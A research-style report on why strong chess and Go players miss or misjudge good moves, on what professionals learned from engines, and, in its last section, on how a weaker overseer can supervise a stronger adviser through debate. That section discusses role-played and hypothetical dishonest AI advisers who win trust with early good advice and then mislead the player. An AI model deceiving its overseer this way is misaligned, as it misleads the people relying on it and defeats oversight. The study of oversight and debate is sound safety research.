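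If masters examine about as many moves as amateurs do, they must be examining better ones, judging them better, or both. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, had players think aloud and found that the first move a skilled player thought of was usually much better than a random legal move.

Later work suggests that this depends on skill. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated an experiment in which 34 players, some of them grandmasters, had listed about three moves per position. Those players' first moves were better on average than their second, and their second better than their third. The 92 players in the new study, who were mostly weaker, listed 2.2 moves on average, and their first was not reliably better than the rest. Among them, higher-rated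 players tended to list more moves, although Raab and colleagues had predicted fewer.

A strong player whose first idea is usually good has little reason to keep looking. Stopping there saves a lot of time, but the player may never consider an unusual move.

### When a familiar move hides a better one

A good first idea can also make a better one harder to find. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by teaching people a method for measuring out water with jugs. When he gave them problems with a much shorter solution, most kept using the method they had learned.

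In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested strong chess players for the effect. They built a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked the players to find the shorter one. The longer way is the smothered mate, a five-move sequence with a queen sacrifice that every trained player knows. The shorter way takes three moves. It begins with the same queen check but continues with a quiet queen move instead of another check.

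Players who missed the shorter mate then saw a second version of the position, with a black bishop moved to a square where it prevented the smothered mate. A group of weaker players saw only this second version. The rating scale has a mean of 1500 points and a standard deviation of 200.

| Players | Number | Average rating | Found the shorter mate when both were possible | Found it when only the shorter mate was possible |
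|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 2554 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Masters | 6 | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | 1895 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | 1677 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | 1506 | Not tested | 0% |

The grandmasters showed no sign of the effect. When the smothered mate was possible, each of the other three groups of experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did when it wasn't. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions badly underestimated the effect, guessing that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter mate.

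The players' spoken thoughts show that everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed never saw the shorter win, rather than seeing and rejecting it, even though they could find it once the familiar mate was gone. The continuation was therefore unconceived in this report's sense, although the players had every concept they needed.

The comparison with weaker players probably exaggerates how much the familiar mate blocked the other one. Candidate Masters typically gave up looking for a shorter mate after about eight seconds. When only the shorter mate was possible, they needed two minutes on average to find it. Many of them might therefore have missed it in eight seconds even with nothing to distract them. Bilalić and colleagues reply, correctly, that the successful players did not search for longer than the others, but those players were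 also stronger and may have needed less time.

Other evidence shows that the familiar idea does interfere with the search. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an eye-tracking experiment with Candidate Masters, first published in *Why good thoughts block better ones*. After finding the smothered mate, the players said they were looking for alternatives, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for that mate and spent little time on those that mattered for the shorter one. Players who had first seen the position with both mates later took 78 seconds to find the shorter mate when it was the only one available, while a similar group who had never seen the first version took 37 seconds.

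*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) repeated the eye-tracking with 17 experts and 17 novices. In one problem, a familiar attacking move was good but not best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at the part of the board relevant to that move, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it.

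The effect is therefore strongest when the familiar move is good enough that the player sees no reason to keep searching. This is usually the case in Go and chess openings, where a conventional move slightly worse than the engine's choice does no visible harm.

Sheridan and Reingold also warn against reading too much into where players look, because some experts who had found the best move looked back at the familiar area to work out how their move would affect the pieces there. Gaze can show that a player attended to a square, but not what the player thought of moving there.

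### When players name the right plan and reject it

Another experiment in *Inflexibility of experts* produced the opposite error. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one chess opening and gave them three similar positions. In the first, Black's best plan began with a well-known pawn advance. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square, which made the plan bad, and the specialists knew this. In the third, the bishop was still there, but a white knight had also moved and the plan worked again.

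All 12 players solved the first two problems. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, and everyone else failed it. Most players mentioned the right plan but discarded it because they thought it was bad. The best players disliked the alternatives too, so they went back to the plan, examined it more closely and saw that the knight's new position made it work.

The players who failed had misjudged the plan. They had learned a sound reason against it and applied it in a position where it no longer held, much as Go players did with the early 3-3 invasion. But these players had chosen the same plan two problems earlier, so it was fresh in their minds. In an ordinary game, some might not have thought of it.

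Players who saw the shorter mate could check that it worked, because it was a tactical problem with a definite answer. The pawn advance was a matter of long-term planning, so a player could see the idea and still not know whether it was good. Most of the famous engine moves are more like the pawn advance, which makes misjudgement more likely, but 12 players and one critical position are too few to show how often it happens.

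### Why some moves come to mind

These experiments show that both errors occur, but they don't show whether thinking of an option and judging it are separate processes. If both depended on the same assessment, leaving a move out would just be a quick way of judging it bad, which is the third position on the two readings.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested this with everyday choices in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. They distinguish two ways of valuing an option. Its cached value is a rough average of how good it has been in the past, which a person can recall with almost no effort. Its context-specific value is how good it would be now, which a person has to work out.

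In one experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and could not eat food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They chose a dinner, then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected. They liked 66% of the listed foods more than average, but only 49% suited the restrictions better than average, compared with 85% of the foods they chose. People mostly thought of foods they generally liked, then chose among them mostly according to the restrictions.

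In a more controlled experiment, participants first learned a point value, from 1 to 12, for each month of the year. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, for which the points were irrelevant. Months with higher values still came to mind more often, but once a month had come to mind, its value had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

A month's value had a modest effect on whether it came to mind. The published estimate implies that the odds of thinking of a month were about 42% higher for the most valuable month than for the least valuable, and about 26% higher in a repeat of the experiment. When the months stood for losses instead of gains, the effect was too small to detect.

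If different information controls which options come to mind and how they are evaluated, a person can judge options well and still choose badly because the best one never came to mind. That supports a real distinction between unconceived and misevaluated moves, and also explains how one error can lead to the other. Suppose Go players learn that shoulder hits on the fifth line are generally bad. The move then has a low cached value and seldom comes to mind, so players do not work out how good it is in the current position.

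Options with a bad reputation can still come to mind. In the experiments with months, people thought of the very worst months slightly more often than mediocre ones. A move that players consider a notorious mistake, as they once did the early 3-3 invasion, may therefore come to mind more easily than one they consider dull.

The separation between generating and evaluating options is also incomplete. In the dinner experiment, foods that suited the restrictions were somewhat more likely to come to mind, so context affected both stages. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* likewise suggests that people may do some evaluation while they generate options. Nobody has run these experiments with chess masters, whose training may let them assess a position before any move comes to mind.

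### Networks that predict human moves

Recording people's thoughts is slow, but millions of their games are freely available. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used such games to train Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, and the bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. Like AlphaGo's human-imitation policy, Maia does not look ahead. Adding a small tree search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

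The original networks matched the human move up to 52.9% of the time, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela Chess Zero that the team tested and 41% for Stockfish. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, a model that also uses the earlier moves of the game. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues compared Maia, Maia-2 and Allie with their own model, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast online games and found Maia-3 the most accurate.

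| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

No model could predict every move, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. But even a perfect model would not show which moves people had considered, because these networks learn only from the moves played. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) also notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a choice.

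Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network predicts rare moves. It counts only how often the network's top prediction is right, so a network could give the same probability to moves that people play once in 1,000 games and moves they play once in 100,000 without lowering its score. The networks are still useful for finding positions where people are unlikely to play an engine's move, but researchers have to ask players to learn why they don't play it.

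### An experiment that could separate the errors

Raab and colleagues come closest to the experiment needed. Their players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to enter other candidates and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. The move grandmasters had identified as best came up in 7% of cases under time pressure and 13% without it. In the two positions requiring long-term planning, it came up in 1% and 5%.

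If those figures count every move the players entered, as the description of the measure suggests, most players who missed the best move had not listed it. But they had only a minute to list candidates, and some positions had several good moves. Players also assessed only their own final choice, so the study does not show how they would have judged the best move if they had seen it. Przewoźnik and Biela (2024), in *Thinking Aloud Indicators in Chess Players' Complex Problem-Solving in a Three-Move Experiment*, counted the moves and options that 16 advanced players mentioned while solving problems. Neither study used engine novelties, and Schut and colleagues have not published the candidate lists they collected from four grandmasters.

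A decisive experiment would use new positions where strong engines agree that one move is clearly best, but a model trained to imitate human players gives that move a very low probability. Professionals would study these positions with plenty of time. They would list the moves they considered, their reasons for rejecting any of them, and the continuation they expected after each. This would show whether they saw the follow-up as well as the move.

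The players would then estimate the chance of winning after each of several moves, without knowing where the moves came from. These would include the engine's move, their own candidates and some equally strange moves that really are bad. Without the bad moves, players would soon learn that the strangest option is always right. The combination of list and estimate would point to the error:

| Was the engine's move on the list? | Player's estimate on seeing it | What probably went wrong |
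|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too low | The player misevaluated it |
| Yes | About right | The player misevaluated the move they chose instead |
| No | About right | The move was unconceived |
| No | Too low | The move was unconceived, and the player would have rejected it anyway |

Asking players to list moves could prompt them to consider some they would otherwise have missed. A second group should therefore choose a move first and then report what they had considered, as in the dinner experiment. Their reports would be less reliable because they depend on memory, but a question asked after the choice could not affect it. If both groups chose the engine's move equally often, making a list probably had little effect.

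The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret, and move 37 probably belongs there for most professionals. Researchers could investigate it by telling some players that a certain kind of move is better than its reputation, without showing them examples. If the players then began to list such moves in new positions, the bad reputation had been keeping them from thinking of those moves. If their lists stayed the same but they rated the moves more highly when shown them, correcting their judgement had not been enough to make them think of the moves.

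## What human learning from engines shows

Nobody has run that experiment, but professionals have been learning from engines since 2016, and some of what they learned is visible in their games. If players had never thought of a good move, seeing it once should be enough to learn it. If they had misjudged moves of that kind, they would have to change how they judge such moves, which takes longer, but they should then choose better even in positions that no engine had shown them.

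Neither prediction clearly separates the two explanations, since learning a missing concept can also improve a player's choices in many positions. An engine on a home computer also displays an estimated chance of winning beside each move it suggests, so a professional who copies the move may have seen that it was good or may just trust the estimate.

### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations and chose its own move. The team then compared the estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the professional made:

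quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move 52% and the player's move 49%, the player scores 97.

Quality hardly changed for 66 years. It rose sharply once superhuman engines had arrived, even after the team allowed for differences between individual players.

The first ten moves were a small exception in the flat period, as they seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again. Shin and colleagues suggest that experts may have found better openings, failed to appreciate them and given them up, which would be misjudgement by a whole profession. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how one player's criticism can lead professionals to abandon a move. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised an eighth move that had become popular and had a respectable record,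 and it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Players who learned the game later may never have considered it.

The timing of the improvement suggests that seeing an engine's moves was not enough to improve human play. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises two other studies of Go. In one, the quality of moves stayed level until a free engine came out in early 2017, almost a year after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and by two points in less than two years. In the other, players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such engines, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

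The soldiers could presumably still see the new moves in their opponents' play, but they had no way to test their own ideas and find out whether each was good. Their lack of improvement fits misjudgement better than oversight, but it is weak evidence because the group was small and they may also have had less time to study. AlphaGo's published games had also shown only a small sample of what an engine would play.

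### What counts as a novel move

Shin and colleagues also examined whether new moves had contributed to the improvement. In each game, they looked for the first move that made the sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their database. If some earlier game shares the first nine moves but none shares the first ten, move 10 is the novel move. The novelty index is 60 minus the novel move's number, so this game scores 50.

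The index tends to fall over time, because a growing database makes it harder to leave recorded play early. After superhuman engines arrived, it jumped. The team then estimated how quality depended on novelty:

quality = 0.598 × A − 0.608 × N + 0.515 × A × N + adjustments

A is 1 for moves made after the arrival of superhuman engines and 0 for earlier ones. N is 1 for a game's novel move and 0 for its other moves. The table shows averages adjusted for the player and the move number, in percentage points relative to non-novel moves made before the engines.

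| | Before superhuman engines | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Difference | −0.608 | −0.093 | |

Before the engines, moves that departed from recorded play were usually worse than average. Afterwards, these novel moves improved nearly twice as much as other moves and were only slightly worse.

These figures do not show that novelty caused the improvement, despite the study's title, and Shin and colleagues leave the causal question open. Only one of the 60 moves they examined in each game is novel, so novel moves account directly for about 3% of the total gain.

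"Novel" here is also very different from "unconceived", because it describes an unrecorded sequence, which can consist entirely of familiar moves in a new combination. More than half of the novel moves come before move 10, and 99% of games have left recorded play by move 21. Almost every professional game therefore contains a novel move, however conventional the players' ideas were. An original plan at move 40 would not count, because the game would already have had its novel move, and AlphaGo's move 37 would almost certainly not count for the same reason.

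### Memorised moves or better judgement

Professionals could have improved just by memorising the moves engines play, which would add to the moves they consider without changing how they judge. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. Among the other 60%, move quality still rose after 2016. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, where almost every board position is new to the player, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

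The rise in novelty held up in similar tests. Players made their first novel move earlier in the game even when that move was not KataGo's choice. The team also added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dating them just before superhuman engines arrived. Sequences copied from those games then no longer counted as new, but the result hardly changed.

When these players chose a move other than KataGo's first choice, they lost less by it than their predecessors had, which is the best evidence here of a change in judgement. But such a move could still have come from an engine, since professionals used several programs and KataGo's second choice is often nearly as good as its first.

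A new board position can also contain familiar parts, so a player who has memorised a good corner sequence can use it on a board that nobody has ever seen. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, show that professionals did this often. The study covered nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. The pattern that became the most common after the engines arrived had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7% of all corner patterns.

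Four corners with eight moves each take up 32 moves, so memorised corners could explain much of the improvement up to about move 32, but they explain later improvement less well. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the rest of the game, so some of the later improvement could come from extra thinking time. The tests by Shin and colleagues make pure memorisation unlikely, but they do not show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

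### Whether Go became more uniform

The same study by Choi and colleagues found that corner play became much more uniform. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns had together made up 8% to 13% of the total. After a free engine became available, their share rose to as much as 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen corner patterns were the same rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

Professionals can draw on fewer corner patterns and still depart from previously recorded games at an earlier move, because they can combine the patterns in many ways. Ten patterns for each of four corners allow 10,000 combinations, before counting the different orders in which players can play them.

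The strongest professionals changed the most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of corner play among the top tenth of players and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because engines do not explain their moves, a player needs considerable skill to understand a new pattern and handle what follows. Weaker professionals could copy the eight moves as easily as anyone, so if Choi and colleagues are right, seeing the moves was not enough for them. The top players may also have studied more with engines.

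Beheim estimates a smaller influence for the engines. He analysed 118,348 Go games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. Opening variety reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately when the engines arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then the rate of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new families of openings appeared. Earlier changes had been much larger, especially in the 1930s, when young professionals such as Go Seigen experimented with radically new openings.

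*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites this record to warn against inferring lasting change from a short burst of novelty. But Beheim's measure compares each period with the one before, so it falls once players stop changing their openings, whether they have returned to old ones or adopted new ones. The first two moves are also too early to show changes like the 3-3 invasion. Beheim did compare games over their first 50 moves, but the groups he found mostly reflect the first two or three.

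*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* also notes that opening variety was falling before superhuman engines existed, as many small communities of players merged into a few large ones. The internet and game databases could therefore explain some of the uniformity. They explain the corner patterns less well, because players had both for years while the share of the top four stayed level.

Professionals had also been moving towards engine play before they had superhuman help. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of games, players chose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often, with a steep rise from 2017. The slower rise before 2017 came from people correcting earlier play.

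In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many groups and areas are unsettled and depend on one another, so that one move can affect several of them. To estimate it, they added stones at random to a position, used KataGo to predict who would own each point at the end, and recorded which groups and areas changed together.

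Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its earlier level. General improvement cannot easily explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from engines to leave more of the board unsettled instead of simplifying early. If they are right, professionals had been overvaluing safety, since they all already knew how to leave a group and play elsewhere.

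The misjudgement reading predicts this kind of broad change in judgement, but the cause is uncertain. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but the timing is weak evidence that those programs caused it. The engines' influence is more plausible for the later peak.

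The study also found that professionals still make serious errors later in the game, counting any move that lost more than three points as serious. In games that either side could still win, professionals after 2016 made almost no serious errors in the first 40 moves. Between moves 80 and 150, 5% to 10% of their moves were serious errors, and the rate approached 15% near the end. Tournament engines kept a low rate throughout, though KataGo was used to evaluate the moves and may favour programs of similar design.

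### Chess after AlphaZero

Top chess players did not make a comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million moves from games between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The moves came from each year's 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. Move quality rose mostly steadily over the period. The young players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet became widely available, but the best players showed no clear gain from neural-network engines.

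Yet some of those players say that AlphaZero changed how they play. Bilalić and colleagues quote Magnus Carlsen, who said in 2019 that his "hero AlphaZero" had influenced him and that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". A player can adopt new plans without becoming more accurate if the old plans were nearly as good. The study also left out the first ten moves of each game, where some of AlphaZero's influence would show.

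Chess players had less to gain than Go players. The best chess engines overtook the best humans in the mid-2000s, so professionals had been learning from stronger programs for more than a decade when AlphaZero appeared. Go professionals went from no superhuman engine to several within about a year. The lack of a jump in chess is therefore poor evidence that AlphaZero's ideas were impossible to learn or that people already had them.

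Most of the evidence on whether engines make chess play more uniform comes from players below the top level or from opinion. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players on an online platform collectively used a narrower range of openings as they gained experience with engine analysis. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed chess experts and reports a perception that engines are making play more alike. But all the respondents said surprise and variability still matter between human opponents, which gives professionals a reason to play known moves that engines rate slightly lower.

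### Two bishops against a knight

All these studies rely on an engine's estimates of positions. Endgame tablebases instead give the true result, with perfect play by both sides, of every possible position with a given small set of pieces. A program builds a tablebase backwards, marking the checkmates first, then the positions from which a player can force one, until it can mark no more. The remaining positions are draws. Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Even strong engines miss some wins when they play these endings without tablebases.

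Chess experts long believed that a king and knight could usually draw against a king and two bishops. Their best-known evidence was a defensive position near the corner that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the whole ending in one of the early tablebases and proved that the bishops generally win. The longest wins take 66 moves, but tournament rules normally let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

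Chess experts had considered this ending and wrongly judged it a draw because they knew no way to break down the defence. They had not conceived of the winning plan, so they misjudged every position that depended on it.

A single computation corrected the verdict, but learning to win the ending was much harder. In the 1980s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, and his colleagues had John Roycroft, a leading expert on chess endgames, try to master it using the database, which showed him perfect play. After long study, Roycroft still had not mastered the ending, even though he knew which side should win.

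Neither prediction about learning fits this case well. Seeing a winning line once was not enough, because the defender can choose different moves the next time. Correcting the belief that the ending was a draw was not enough either, because a player still has to know which of two won positions is closer to the win and what to aim for next. The tablebase gives the number of moves remaining, but no general idea that would let a person find those moves without looking them up.

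Roycroft may have lacked a concept that someone could have taught him, or the winning moves may depend on so many exceptions that no short set of ideas covers them. In the second case, more examples would help only a player who could remember them all. One expert's failure is not enough to show which explanation is right. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles improved after a few examples per concept, so at least some of what they learned was easier to turn into a usable idea than the winning method with two bishops.

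## What each reading implies for overseeing a stronger player

Roycroft had time to study the two bishops and a database to check every move against. An overseer, who must approve, reject or correct a stronger player's choices, has to decide before knowing how they turn out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, names the two possible errors: over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Which error an overseer is likely to make depends on whether they fail to think of the stronger player's moves or misjudge them.

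A chess position from *AI debate*, a 2023 forum post, shows how. It is White's turn. White's king is on g2, with pawns on f4, g4 and h2, and a black pawn on f5 can capture the one on g4. White wants to push the g-pawn to g5 and attack. The engine scores below are in pawns, and positive numbers favour White.

| White's move | What it does | Engine score |
|---|---|---|
| h3 | Protects the g4 pawn and prepares g5 for later | +2 |
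| Kh1 | Moves the king aside | 0 |
| g5 | Advances at once | 0 |
| h4 | Prepares g5 for the next move, but lets Black capture on g4 | −2 |

### When the overseer has not thought of the move

Suppose the stronger player proposes h3, which the overseer never considered because h4 looked more energetic. The player explains the plan, which is to move a rook to g1, the king to h1 and the other rook to h2 before advancing the pawn to g5. An overseer with sound judgement can now see that h3 is good without having found the plan themselves.

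Checking a move can be much easier than finding it. *Deception Chess* describes an experiment in which a weak player took advice from stronger ones. The weak player said the advisers suggested many moves "that I recognized as good, but would otherwise not consider".

But a main line is only one sequence, and a move's value depends on the alternatives too:

value of a move = the lowest value, over the opponent's replies, that remains after the player's best follow-up to each

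If the overseer judges every position correctly, leaving out one of the player's follow-ups can only make them rate the move too low, and leaving out one of the opponent's replies can only make them rate it too high. The stronger player has an incentive to point out the follow-up, so showing the main line prevents many wrongful vetoes. It does less to prevent wrongful approvals, because a player who is dishonest or mistaken about h4 will not point out what is wrong with it.

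Even an honest main line helps only if the overseer can follow it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences engines recommend are often too difficult for most players, especially non-experts.

### When the overseer sees the line and misjudges it

The forum poster answered questions as two imaginary AI advisers, an honest one who recommended h3 and a dishonest one who recommended h4. A player who estimated their own Chess.com rating at about 1450 questioned both, decided with 75% confidence that the dishonest adviser was trustworthy, and chose h4.

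The dishonest adviser had already shown what happens if Black takes the pawn:

1.h4 fxg4 2.Bh7+ Kh8 3.Ng6+ Kxh7 4.Nxf8+ Kg8 5.Nxe6

White gives up a bishop to draw out the king, and the knight then captures a rook and a bishop before Black's queen takes it. White ends up with a rook for a knight and a pawn, one point ahead by the usual count. The player saw this and accepted the adviser's claim that Black could not safely take on g4, but the capture is good for Black. Even after checking with an engine, the player could not see why Black was winning six moves later.

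This player saw the important reply but misjudged where it led, and so approved a bad move and passed over a good one. Showing them more lines would have helped only if one had ended in a position they could judge. Professionals, similarly, could see the whole board when they took move 37 for a mistake.

People also reject good advice outside games. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been right in about two thirds of those cases. The published averages imply that the advice was right in about 75% of all trials, which partly explains the two-thirds figure. They also imply that participants overrode right advice about 28% of the time and wrong advice about 39% of the time, so participants could tell the two apart, but not well. Even novices at the board game Diplomacy did not follow an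 AI's advice blindly, according to *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024).

### When the overseer lacks the concept

The honest adviser explained why White's extra material might not be enough. Discussing the same series of captures after Kh1, it pointed out that the pawns were blocked, which made Black's knight very strong and left White's rooks with little to do. A player who knows how blocked pawns affect knights and rooks can use this explanation, but a beginner who knows only that a rook is worth five points and a knight three can repeat it without being able to tell whether these advantages outweigh Black's missing material. Some knowledge may be impossible to explain, as the winning method with two bishops was for Roycroft.

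Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, criticise methods for explaining AI decisions for often assuming that the expert understands the problem perfectly and can easily judge the right action. They argue that making move 37 predictable to an expert would be far harder than handling the cases these methods were designed for.

An overseer who cannot evaluate advice at all can only decide how far to trust the adviser. Suppose honest advice is worth +2 and dishonest advice −2, like h3 and h4, and the overseer's own choice is worth f. If the adviser is honest with probability p, following the advice is better when

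2p − 2(1 − p) > f, which means p > (2 + f) / 4

An overseer who would otherwise play Kh1 has an f of 0 and should follow the advice only if the adviser is more likely honest than not. If the overseer's own best move is worth −1, a 25% chance that the adviser is honest is enough. The safety of a veto therefore depends on the move the overseer would play instead. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) likewise predicts that a player in a nearly hopeless position will follow an adviser who is probably hostile.

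### A rival who looks for the flaw

These gaps call for different kinds of help.

| What the overseer lacks | Seeing the main line | Hearing a rival's objections | Watching strong players finish the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's move or follow-up | Usually enough | Rarely needed | Rarely needed |
| The opponent's best reply | Helps only if the line includes it | Helps | Helps |
| Sound judgement of the resulting position | Does not help | Helps if the argument reaches a position the overseer can judge | Helps |
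| The concept behind the move | Does not help | Helps if the argument breaks down into steps the overseer can check | Shows whether the move works, but not why |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed supervising AI systems that are stronger than their overseers by having a rival system argue against them. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

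Irving and colleagues use Go as their model. If AlphaZero shows a weaker player a single move, the player cannot judge it. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and even a novice can count the score. An overseer could judge h4 the same way, with one engine continuing as White and another as Black. The overseer would not need to think of the capture on g4 or understand why it works.

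They also give a mathematical argument. Let H be a check that the judge can carry out quickly. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes H?", where x is the adviser's answer. With a rival who can raise any objection y, the judge can settle a harder kind of question:

is there an x such that, for every y, H(x, y) holds?

An overseer judging a chess move must ask whether it holds up against every reply. Each further round of debate lets the judge settle questions with one more layer of moves or replies. If the number of rounds can grow in proportion to some fixed power of the question's size, a perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows in the same way, however long it takes. In theory, then, a judge could use debate to oversee players far stronger than themselves.

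The argument assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge's final check is sound. The original version also assumed that the honest side could run exponentially long computations. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest side that can use exponentially many.

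Irving and colleagues tested a simple debate about images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it did not. The result shows that a rival can help choose evidence, but not that people can judge a verbal debate, because the judge did not have to weigh arguments in words.

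Most debates also stop before reaching anything as clear as a final score, so the judge's own judgement matters again. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who already believes a false statement may never be talked out of it. Among other remedies, they suggest a majority vote of several judges. A vote can cancel out individual mistakes, but professionals generally rejected the early 3-3 invasion for the same reason, so a vote would have rejected it too.

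Missing concepts are a problem too, although a judge can sometimes check that a conclusion follows from agreed premises without knowing what all the words mean. Irving and colleagues doubt that such checks are enough in general, because people often reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can write down as rules.

Finishing the game may not show whether a move was good either, because the losing side may have made its mistake later. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but not which moves were errors. To compare h3 with h4, the overseer would need to see several games played on from each move, all between equally strong players.

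### Weak players with dishonest advisers

In the exchange about h3 and h4, the advisers answered only the player's questions and did not respond to each other, so it was not a full debate. The player asked the honest adviser about several plans but never about the capture on g4. The post's author thinks asking about it would have exposed the disagreement, although the player might still have believed the wrong adviser.

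The same post contains a written debate about another position, in which the advisers did answer each other. All three players who gave a choice picked the dishonest adviser's move. This is weak evidence, because the two moves were close in strength and one of the three players was rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, well above the level the test was meant for. Still, the weakest player reported that they had not thought of the better move and agreed with it when they saw it, but rejected it because they could not verify the long line that the honest adviser gave to support it.

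*Deception Chess* used whole games. In the first game, a player rated roughly 800 to 900 faced a program that the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. The player had three advisers rated about 1500 to 1600, one honest and two who wanted the player to lose. The player won, but guessed with 70% confidence that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The player had concentrated on judging the moves and had not tried to test the advisers.

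Luck also played a part. The dishonest advisers gave mostly good advice early on to win the player's trust, and the program collapsed before they could do much damage. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move that was a mistake. One of the dishonest advisers warned that the queen might get trapped, a danger it had invented but that turned out to be real, and the player chose a safer move.

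Nine moves later, the honest adviser proposed 30.f7, which gave up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, and the others rejected it as suspicious. This wrongful veto did no harm because White won anyway. The honest adviser later wondered whether it would have been better not to suggest moves that looked so suspicious. Miller and colleagues had predicted this problem in their proposal for chess advisers that might be friendly or hostile. They wrote that a friendly adviser may need to suggest moves that are strong and also look strong to the player. If so, part of the stronger player's advantage is lost even when that stronger player is honest.

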